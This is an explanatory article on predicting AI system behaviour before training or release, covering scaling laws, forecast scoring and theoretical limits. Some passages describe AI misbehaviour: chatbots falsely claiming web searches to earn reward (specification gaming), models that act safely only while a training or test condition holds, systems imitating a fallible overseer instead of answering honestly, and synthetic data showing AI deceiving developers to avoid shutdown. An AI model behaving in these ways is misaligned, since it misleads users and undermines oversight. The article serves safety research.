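# Predicting how an AI system will behave before it is built

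## What it means to predict a system that does not exist yet

AI companies must make their largest decisions before they can observe the results. They commit money and chips to a training run months before the model is finished, and they release the model before seeing how it handles the problems the public will bring to it. Behaviour prediction is the attempt to estimate in advance how well such a system will perform and what it will tend to do. Methods range from fitting a curve to the results of small models to relying on the judgement of someone who has watched many models train.

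*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Casares et al., 2023) defines AI predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate "key validity indicators of present and future AI ecosystems". A validity indicator is a measurable outcome such as correctness or safety. An ecosystem is a set of systems, users and tasks, ranging from one person asking one chatbot one question to the whole field some years from now. The paper compares six self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One fails mainly on winding roads, so a passenger who knows the route can predict fairly well whether the car will succeed. Another is unpredictable despite having the same success rate, because neither the road nor fog explains its failures.

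The formal version measures unpredictability, Q, as the smallest expected error that any permitted predictor can reach:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], taken over all predictors p̂ in a family F with budget b

Here v is the outcome and S is a rule that scores the forecast against it. Q therefore depends on the predictors as well as on the system, because a better formula may accurately predict behaviour that a simple one predicts poorly. Q often cannot fall below a certain level, because no predictor can remove real randomness from the outcome. A low Q does not mean that the system works well, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

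The most important property here is what Zhou and colleagues call hypotheticality, which means that one can query the predictor about systems nobody has built. The target system is the one whose behavior is being predicted. The predictor may be a fitted curve, a trained model, a language model or a person.

### How developers make a language model

Most target systems today are large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining, usually the longest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. Loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, and it grows with both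 the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a judge gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and the inputs it receives later.

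### One query from start to finish

A usable prediction combines a system description (what the predictor knows about the target system), a situation, and a probability distribution over results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure in a test of 682 real training runs. The forecaster receives a run's settings, a description of the task, excerpts of the code and the first fifth of the training curve. It must then predict a median, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile for each of eight later points. A single number would not show whether the forecaster is nearly sure or guessing. In one question, the forecaster sees the first 86 of 430 steps of a reinforcement-learning run on mathematics problems and must predict whether the average reward will keep rising.

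Those runs have already begun. Suppose instead that a developer has only a plan for its next chatbot, and wants to know how often the chatbot will falsely tell users that it has searched the web.

The system described here has the same architecture as the current chatbot and twice the training compute. Its pretraining data are 70% web pages, 20% code and 10% records of tool use. In reinforcement learning, an answer earns 1 point if it matches a reference answer and a further 0.1 if its text reports a web search. The situation is ordinary consumer conversation with the search tool switched on. The result to be predicted is the number of replies per 100,000 that report a search that does not appear in the tool's log. Without the log as the criterion, two people could read the same conversations and arrive at different totals.

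The current chatbot, which was trained without a search bonus, makes 40 such false reports per 100,000 replies. Size and data alone give the predictor little reason to move far from 40, but the reward does, because the bonus depends on what the reply reports and nothing checks the log. A reply that falsely claims a search therefore earns the same 0.1 as one that reports a real search. How common these false reports become depends on how often the model happens to produce them during training and on how many questions it can answer correctly without searching. The predictor knows neither, so its forecast has to be wide, with a median of 120, a 10% chance of less than 50, and a 10% chance of more than 400.

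There is some evidence that a description without the reward would leave out something important. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised frontier models' rate of specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

The developer then trains and releases the chatbot. A grader, in practice usually another language model with written instructions, finds 210 false reports in 100,000 replies. The predicted median is too low by a factor of 1.75, but the count falls within the stated range. The simple guess that the new chatbot would behave like the old one is too low by a factor of 5.25.

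OpenAI has published a real case close to this one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in 20 different ways. They took conversations that users had held with earlier models and had the new model write the next reply. Two of the 20 categories concern false accounts of tool use:

| Per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast | Observed after release |
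|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator and presenting it as a search) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is nearly exact. The second is too low by a factor of 21, and the old rate would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their replay set-up and the live product, which may well be fixable. But they already had the trained model, while the developer with the search bonus has only a plan.

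### Four cases

How hard a query is depends a good deal on how the target system is related to systems the predictor already knows.

A scale-up follows the recipe of earlier models with more compute, parameters or data. The predictor has results from smaller models, sometimes in a range of sizes, but none at the new size. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know the test accuracy of several hypothetical models before it pays to pretrain one. The usual tool is scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of smaller models.

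A retrained variant is an existing model that the developer trains further on new data or with a new reward. The predictor can measure the starting model thoroughly but has not seen the effect of the new training, which may change behaviour the developer did not mean to change. The chatbot with the search bonus is a mixed case because it is a scale-up, but predicting its behaviour also requires predicting the effect of a changed reward, as with a retrained variant.

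A new design has an architecture or a training method with no close precedent. The predictor has to rely on systems that are only loosely similar, and the records of those systems may leave out a quantity that matters for the new one. For example, OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, improved with more thinking time. Records of only the sizes, data and scores of earlier models would not have included thinking time.

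When predicting a future deployment, the model is already finished, and anyone with access can test it as often as they like. The predictor hasn't yet seen who the users will be, what they will ask, or which tools the product will connect to the model. GPT-5.4 was at this stage when Williams and colleagues made their forecasts.

In all four cases, it matters whether the predictor is interpolating or extrapolating. A curve fitted to models with 1 to 10 billion parameters interpolates when it is used to predict a model with 5 billion and extrapolates when it is used to predict one with 100 billion. Many curves can pass close to the same points within the fitted range but diverge outside it, so a good fit gives little reason to prefer one of them for predictions beyond that range. Differences other than size can also require extrapolation. A model of familiar size trained with an unfamiliar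 reward does, while a retrained variant may not if the predictor has seen many similar retrainings.

### Four targets

"How will it behave?" can mean at least four things, and people who argue over whether AI is predictable are often talking about different ones.

Of four things we might predict about a future system, training loss is the easiest to define and the furthest from anything a user would notice. Capability is what the system is able to do, such as solving a given class of equations. Propensity is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Frequency in real use is how often a behaviour occurs when people use the product.

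Loss is an average over all the text, so a correct forecast of loss can miss a capability altogether. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to long multiplication, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0 as it goes from hopeless to perfect. The overall loss drops by only 0.0002, too little to see on a chart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, says that researchers can predict aggregate loss before training, but that abrupt transitions during training break that kind of extrapolation for individual capabilities.

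Propensity differs from capability in its mathematics as well. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of test-taking, in which the chance of success on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b the item's difficulty, a the sharpness of the transition and σ the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band. Their example offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too cautious takes the first offer and a reckless one takes the third, though both may be able to do the sum. Across the six model families they tested, capability and propensity together predicted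 results better than either alone.

Knowing what an AI system will be able to do is not enough to predict what it will do. Every current chatbot can write "I looked this up", so even a perfect forecast of capability would not tell us whether a future chatbot will write it without having searched.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's propensity for a behaviour is not enough to predict the behaviour's frequency, which also depends on what people ask. Suppose a chatbot makes a false report in 5% of the conversations that call for a search, and never elsewhere. If 2% of conversations call for a search, the rate is 100 false reports per 100,000 conversations. If users come to treat the product as a search engine and that share rises to 6%, the rate rises to 300, even though the model is the same. OpenAI's data may contain a similar effect. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical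 misbehaviour often varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although they caution that changes to the product's standing instructions confound the comparison.

### Scoring a forecast

An error of 0.05 can't be interpreted without knowing how hard the question was. Forecasters therefore compare their error with that of a baseline, a simple rule such as repeating the last observed value or assuming that the new model will match the old one. The skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's. If a forecast misses a test score by 0.05 and the baseline misses it by 0.20, the skill is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Because the units cancel, Zhao and colleagues can use the skill score to pool runs measured by loss with runs measured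 by reward.

A forecast's skill depends on the baseline it is compared with and the scale used to measure the errors. In the invented search example, the forecast missed by 90 and the baseline by 170, which gives a skill of 0.47. Measuring the errors on logarithms of the same rates gives a skill of 0.66.

For rare behaviours, the ratio between the forecast and observed rates usually matters more than the difference. Multiplicative error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, so it treats over- and underestimates alike. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a true rate of 10 per 100,000, for which estimates of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. The choice of measure can change which forecast looks worst. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 127.2 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies and observed 322.3.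 That difference of about 195 is much larger than the 33.5 for calculator hacking, but the forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so they add a half to every count and one to every total before dividing.

Some decisions don't require an accurate prediction of the rate. Directional accuracy is the share of cases in which the forecast is right about whether something will rise or fall. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) measures how well the predictor orders systems. It is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the exact reverse, and around 0 for no relation. If a predictor gives 100, 200 and 400 for three models whose true rates are 10, 20 and 40, its rank correlation is 1, even though each prediction is ten times too high. We could use this predictor to choose the safest of the three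 models, but not to decide whether any of them is safe enough.

For a calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events assigned a 70% chance happen, and about 80% of outcomes fall between the forecast's 10th and 90th percentiles. (OpenAI also uses "rate calibration" for something simpler, the closeness of forecast rates to observed ones.) Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because a forecaster who always quotes the long-run average has it. The Brier score also rewards sharpness. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. If an event truly has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and one who says 90% can expect 0.25. The 0.21 is an example of the floor in Zhou and colleagues' definition. The Brier score is what statisticians call proper, meaning that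 forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. Negative log-likelihood is also proper, but it penalizes confident misses far more heavily. Williams and colleagues used it for their formal tests, and pretraining applies it to each token as loss.

A prediction score means little if the forecaster could have known the answer. In a back-test, the predictor sees only earlier or smaller systems, and the researcher scores it on a later or larger one whose result is already known. Back-tests are quick and take few resources, but known results can easily influence them. The answer may be in the predictor's training data, or the researcher may try ten methods and report the one that worked. Zhao and colleagues fixed their three main test sets before evaluating any model, and kept runs that share part of their history on the same side of the split.

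A pre-registered forecast closes more of these gaps, because the forecaster fixes it in writing before anyone can see the outcome. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes testing how well people understand a new system by having them predict the results of its evaluations before the evaluations are run. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved their method and registered new ones on 20 April, when the model was already in use. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the later forecasts were blind to the results, although the results already existed.

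## Theoretical limits on predicting behaviour in new conditions

Committing to a forecast in advance gives the forecaster no new information. For some questions about a future system, the evidence available beforehand is consistent with several answers, and no analysis of it can show which is correct. Theorists have tried to work out which questions these are and how much can still be said about them.

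### Many systems fit the same record

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a company trains a system only on safe answers, and some condition E holds throughout training but stops holding after release. E might be "the date is before the release" or "the conversation looks like a test", and some models can already recognise tests. Define "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise". Every answer in the training data is both safe and saferous, so the training fits a saferous system as well as a safe one. The company will find out which it has only after the release. Ebtekar and colleagues add that one can see most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to abandon its safety training) as ways of introducing such an E.

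The argument also has a counting form, which mathematicians call a No Free Lunch theorem. Suppose a function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and we have seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible output for 0. A forecaster who weighs them all equally has therefore learned nothing about that output. One such function returns its input x unchanged, so it turns 0 into 0. Another adds (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to x and keeps the remainder after division by 19. It also fits the observations, because the product is zero at all three points, but it turns 0 into 9.

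Nearly everyone prefers the first function, usually defending it as simpler. The same defence favours "safe" over "saferous", which needs an extra clause about E. This defence is probably right in practice, but it assumes a language in which to measure simplicity. If "saferous" were a basic word, "safe" would need the extra clause. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can present any set of prior probabilities as a preference for simplicity, by choosing a code that gives the shortest names to the favoured hypotheses. A good track record doesn't justify preferring simple rules either. Expecting them to work on the next problem because they worked on every earlier one is itself an inference from seen cases to unseen ones, so the same counting argument applies to it.

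One proposed answer starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that makes predictions with every possible computer program at once and gives shorter programs more weight. The proposal measures a program's length relative to everything the forecaster already has, including stored data, software and the internet. Another predictor can then achieve substantially lower log loss only if its code already contains extra information about the data to come. This result only compares methods and does not guarantee accurate forecasts. The method also needs unlimited computation, so nobody can run it. For predicting AI systems, its main use may be in diagnosing failures. Improving the forecasting method is worthwhile if a better one could have found the answer in the available evidence; otherwise, only new evidence will help.

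The same theory is relevant to how much weight a forecaster should give a long safe record. A forecaster scored on the whole record can let the probability of a break in the record shrink towards zero, because no short rule would predict a break after exactly that many safe answers. But Ebtekar and colleagues show that a forecaster scored only from a marked boundary onward must keep some minimum probability on a break, however long the record before the boundary. A product release seems to be such a boundary.

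The forecaster's idea of simplicity also matters less than what the training process favours. Training selects one of the many functions that fit the data, and if it reliably selects functions that are simple in some stable sense, a forecaster can learn that sense. Ebtekar and colleagues cite some evidence that it does, a proof that among wide networks of a certain kind, a disproportionate share of parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. It remains an open question whether this extends to short programs in general and to the training methods developers use. What is simple for a network can also surprise people, as in emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow fault makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations.

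### Bounds on choices in an unseen environment

Underdetermination doesn't always leave everything open. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far a system's past choices restrict its choices somewhere new. They make three main assumptions:

- The system acts as if it had a causal model of its environment, meaning a set of variables and mechanisms that determine how each depends on the others.
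- It chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to that model, and the observer can see the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- It is "grounded", which means that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every option in the training environment.

The observer sees the circumstances, choices and results, but not the internal model.

The first assumption has some independent support. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system which performs well across a wide enough range of tasks must encode a model of its environment in its behaviour. Training such a system is therefore at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. The proof covers only environments that the system can observe completely, and it does not show how the system uses the model.

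Bellot and colleagues use the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 so that as many patients as possible do well. Blood pressure also affects the result. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of patient, A to E, who differ in ways that nobody records. During training only A and D have good blood pressure. The developer then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen:

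| Who does well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, both models | C, D (40%) | A, B, D (60%) |
| With the second drug, first model | D (20%) | A, C, D, E (80%) |
| With the second drug, second model | B, C, D, E (80%) | A, D (40%) |

A system with the first model will choose treatment 1, and a system with the second will choose treatment 0. More data from the training environment would not help, because every frequency there is the same under both models.

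We can still work out the limits. Patients A and D already had good blood pressure, so their results carry over. Both do well on treatment 1, so it will help between 40% and 100% of all patients. Only D does well on treatment 0, so that treatment will help between 20% and 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 is therefore between −40 and +80 percentage points. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

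When can an observer rule out an option? In a case like this one, with no further circumstances to consider, option d* is out if some other option d satisfies

P_d(z, y) > P_d*(z, y) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here z is the new condition and y is a good result. P_d(z, y) is the share of training cases under option d that met the condition and had a good result. The left side is the worst case for d and the right side is the best case for d*. Suppose 80% of the patients in training had good blood pressure, and that among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, as before. The inequality becomes 80% > 40% + 20%, so every model that fits the data predicts that treatment 1 works better. At these success rates, the prediction is certain whenever more than two thirds of the training patients have good blood pressure.

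This bound is tight, because whenever the inequality fails for every alternative to d*, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that fit the data and disagree about the choice. Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range. If the observer knows only that the causes of blood pressure will change, and not how, the bound is empty. The advantage of either treatment could then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the past data were. Partial knowledge gives something in between. If 90% of the new patients will have good blood pressure, compared with 40% in training, treatment 1 could be worse by at most 0.55, while the bound for treatment 0 remains at the empty value of −1. (The formula for this case isn't tight, so the true range may be narrower.)

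Weaker assumptions about the system widen the bounds. With exact grounding, treatment 1's advantage is at least −0.4 and treatment 0's is at least −0.8. If the system's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, these lower bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88. The system may also pursue a proxy, such as its own notion of health, instead of the result the observer records. If the proxy indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded result is good, the lower bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the relation between the proxy and the recorded result is unknown, both lower bounds fall to −1.

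Some questions about a system cannot be answered from its behaviour, even in the training environment. One is whether its internal model implies that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group, which is a common definition of fairness. Observed behaviour is always compatible with no difference between the two outcomes, and also with a large difference.

It is unclear how well the assumption that a system maximises something fits a language model, whose choices can change with the wording of a question in ways that are hard to describe as maximising anything. Without that assumption, behaviour would be even less constrained. However, the bounds apply only to predictions based on behaviour alone, and knowledge of the model's internal workings or of how training usually turns out could narrow them. They best fit predictions about a future deployment of an existing model,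 because an observer can collect as many of its choices as needed. A scaled-up model or a new design has no choices to observe yet, so the predictor must first estimate how it will behave in training, and then has the same uncertainty about its behaviour outside training.

### Goals that agree in training and part later

In the medical example, the observer knows roughly what the system is trying to achieve. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training doesn't determine the system's goal. It studies how to train a system to report honestly what it has worked out about facts its developers can't observe.

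A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in every situation that training covers, the same behaviour is optimal for both. For example, a system might learn to judge whether computer code is correct using labels from a human engineer. If every label is right, the system may learn either to give the correct answer or to give the answer the engineer would give, and it would get a perfect score in training either way. Suppose the system later meets code with faults so subtle that the engineer would miss one in five. A system that learned to give the correct answer would flag every fault if it had the skill, while one that learned to give the engineer's answer would flag 80% of them.

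Friedl and colleagues prove that if training could produce any system that performs optimally in the training situations, and the engineer makes mistakes in some other situation, training may produce the system that imitates the engineer. If the training labels contain mistakes that follow a pattern the system can learn, every system that performs optimally in training will imitate the engineer, because honest answers no longer earn the highest reward.

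The first result depends heavily on the word "indifferent". Real training favours some goals over others, just as it favours some functions over others that fit the same data, and it may well make honesty more likely than imitation, or the reverse. The theorem shows what is possible but not how likely it is. A perfect training score is therefore not evidence about which of the two goals the system has learned. A predictor needs evidence from situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour, or from experience with how similar training has turned out.

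### Predicting a stronger player

Developers often want to predict the behaviour of systems that will be better at a task than anyone making the predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, discussed this problem in essays such as *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He later called it Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had argued that an author can't realistically write a character much more intelligent than himself.

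If a club chess player could name the exact move a champion would make in every position, he could make those moves himself and play as well as the champion. He doesn't play that well, so there must be positions in which he can't name the champion's move, even though he can be almost certain that the champion will win.

The club player may still predict most of the champion's moves, including standard openings and forced recaptures. The argument also fails if he can consult a copy of the champion or an equally strong chess program. This is one reason it is easier to predict a finished model, which researchers can run, than a model that nobody has trained.

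Yudkowsky also distinguished this kind of uncertainty from randomness. A well-calibrated club player might give the champion's actual move a probability of 70% in every position. A machine that drew its moves at random from the club player's probabilities would be exactly as hard to predict, move by move. But it would match the champion for 40 moves in a row in fewer than one game in a million (0.7⁴⁰), and a decent opponent would soon beat it. The champion's moves are uncertain only to the club player, and they are all chosen to win. A forecast that treats each move as an independent draw therefore gets the result of the game badly wrong.

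Predicting the result takes much less information. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players from their past games, a player who is D points stronger has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the standard model of test-taking, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty of the item. No knowledge of the moves goes into it.

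A predictor can forecast the results of a system more capable than itself if the system is trying to achieve those results and the predictor knows roughly how strong the system is. Such results include win rates, test scores and the share of tasks completed. The predictor usually can't forecast the methods the system will use. For example, the developer of the chatbot with a search bonus can be fairly confident that its average reward will rise during training. But the developer cares about whether the chatbot will search more or falsely report more searches, and probably can't predict that.

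Ruling out a move because it looks bad is also risky, since a sound queen sacrifice looks like a blunder to a weak player. Bellot and colleagues allow an observer to exclude an option only if it is worse in every internal model that fits the data, and a club player may not think of the model the champion is using. The argument also depends on knowing the goal. If a system has learned a different goal from the one its developer intended, as in the code example, greater ability makes the developer's confident forecast more likely to be wrong.

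### Forecasts that change the outcome

The discussion so far has assumed that the target system stays the same while the predictor studies it. But developers commission forecasts in order to act on them, and their actions may change the result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. A forecast is stable if it is still the best one after people have responded to it. The paper proves that repeatedly refitting the forecast to the latest data converges to a stable point if the forecast affects the data weakly enough and the loss function is well behaved.

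If a developer responds strongly to a forecast, no single forecast may be accurate. Suppose the developer of the search chatbot will release it unchanged if the forecast is 100 false reports per 100,000 replies or fewer, and the true rate will then be 150. If the forecast is higher, the developer will add an automatic check against the tool's log, and the true rate will be 60. Any forecast up to 100 will therefore be too low, and any forecast above 100 will be too high. The smallest possible error is about 40, from a forecast just over 100. Two conditional forecasts, 150 without the check and 60 with it, would both be correct and would tell the developer more.

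When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can prove accurate. If a prediction that most programmers will adopt a coding assistant leads other companies to build tools for it, most programmers may adopt it as a result. A prediction that few will adopt it could come true just as easily. Accuracy then gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either prediction, and the one they choose partly determines the outcome.

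Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, apply this to language models used as predictors. They worry that a model trained to be accurate might choose whichever self-fulfilling prediction makes the world easiest to predict, even if people would not want it to come true. They suggest asking the model what would happen if nobody read its answer. This removes the self-fulfilling loop but makes the forecast hard to score, since people normally do read the answer. One way to address this is to seal some forecasts at random until the outcome is known and score only those.

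*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating prediction from the choice of which forecast to publish. The predictor treats publishing a forecast as an intervention and estimates what would follow from each possible forecast. These are ordinary conditional questions, so each has a definite answer given the data, even if no forecast would come true once published. Separate code then chooses the forecast, using explicit criteria that people can audit. If several forecasts would come true, the code picks among them, and if none would, it can pick the one with the smallest error.

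Bengio and colleagues also require that training never reward the predictor for the effects of its published forecasts. Developers may record those effects, but only as ordinary data for a later training run. Without this rule, a predictor could lower its error by making the world more predictable. The proposal is still theoretical, and for some parts of the system it states requirements without saying how to meet them. Recording the effects for later runs also leaves another way for a prediction to influence the AI system it describes, because text about AI systems becomes training data for the next ones.

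Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this route directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Each model received 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. The first had the ordinary mixture. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the web text, and repeated remaining text to fill the gap. The other two had the ordinary mixture plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and stories. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers to avoid being shut down, while in the other's they chose the aligned action.

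The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each of which put the model in the position of an AI assistant and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. They did not target the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. Before any training as an assistant, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

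| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence is much stronger for the aligned examples than for the misaligned ones. The misaligned examples raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the rise may only mean that the model had moved closer to guessing. The rise also didn't appear on the textbook questions. With the aligned examples, the rate fell to 9%, which guessing can't explain. It also fell to 6% on the textbook questions, which shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular situations. However, the error bars cover only different wordings of the prompt, not repeated training runs, each of which took about 20,000 hours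 on an H100 chip. It is also uncertain how far choices on a two-option test reflect what a much larger model would do in use.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants, using 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on misaligned examples had done worse than the ordinary model before this training but now did better, so ranking the finished assistants by the earlier results would have put these two in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

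A single published forecast is unlikely to have an effect this large. A 100,000-token document is 1/50,000 of the 5 billion synthetic tokens that each of the two models received during the first stage. All writing about how AI systems behave, including forecasts, could together matter more. To account for this, a predictor would need to know what the training text contains about AI. A system description that lists only "70% web pages" doesn't provide that information.

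## Forecasting large models from small ones: tests of scaling laws

When a developer scales up a model, the training recipe and its unnoticed effects stay the same. The developer can therefore train a series of small models and extrapolate the trend to the large one.

### From small runs to a forecast

Each small model has to follow the planned recipe, but some settings must change with size, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A model with unsuitable settings has a higher loss than it should for its compute, which distorts the trend. Developers count compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and usually estimate it as 6 × parameters × tokens, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

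The developer then measures each small model's loss on the same held-out text and fits the curve

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. The rest of the loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute C multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−b).

Suppose three models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP have losses of 2.70, 2.408 and 2.201. The loss fell by 0.292 and then by 0.207, which is 0.709 times as much. If that ratio holds, the next two tenfold increases in compute will lower the loss by 0.147 and 0.104, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP should reach about 1.95. The fitted power law has an exponent of b ≈ 0.15, and the loss approaches E ≈ 1.70 as compute grows.

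Suppose the developer misreads the middle loss as 2.418, which is 0.01 too high. The decreases become 0.282 and 0.217, their ratio rises to 0.77, and the forecast drops to about 1.91. The forecast is lower because the curve now seems to flatten more slowly. At 100 times the compute of the largest small model, the forecast error is more than four times the measurement error, and at 10,000 times the compute it would be more than nine times as large. More small runs would average out random errors like this, but they would not reveal whether the formula stops holding somewhere above the fitted range.

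To forecast the score on some test, the developer fits another curve, from loss to score. A common choice is S-shaped:

Accuracy = c + (m − c) / (1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

Here c is the score from guessing, m the highest score the models can reach, L₀ the loss at the midpoint and s the steepness. For a test with four options per question, c is 25%. Two such curves might look like this:

| | Loss 2.70 | Loss 2.408 | Loss 2.201 | Forecast at loss 1.95 |
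|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 100%, L₀ = 2.0, s = 10 | 25% | 26% | 34% | 72% |
| m = 60%, L₀ = 2.1, s = 10.7 | 25% | 26% | 34% | 54% |

Both curves fit the small models equally well, but their predictions for the large model differ by 18 points. The small models are all on the flat lower part of the curve, where scores give almost no information about the ceiling. The misread loss would add to the error, since the first curve gives 78% at a loss of 1.91.

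### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early case in which a developer used these methods on its main model and checked the result. OpenAI fitted the same kind of curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, then used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

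OpenAI also registered forecasts for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, before training finished. These used models with up to 1,000 times less compute and the formula

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 success in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 1,000 counts for as much as a rise from 1 in 10 to certainty. Progress is therefore visible long before a model solves a problem reliably. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups according to how smaller models had done on them. It reports very accurate forecasts for the third-easiest group and nearly as good ones for the rest, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

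The GPT-4 forecast is good evidence that extrapolation over three orders of magnitude can work, but only for a favourable choice of problems. The method requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, so it doesn't apply to problems that the small models never solve. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

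The same report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend from earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth making at the time, when a good bet may have lost or a bad one won. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, published a test that others could check. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. Their curve also includes M, the number of training tokens per parameter. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be the best use of the compute, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The curve is

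L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))C^(−η)

so a change in M shifts the reducible loss up or down but leaves the exponent η the same. Five small runs, the largest with 411 million parameters, were enough to forecast the loss of two models that took about 300 times as much compute. Both forecasts were within 0.7%. The test wasn't blind, since Gadre and colleagues had compared their chosen small configurations with models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters while designing it.

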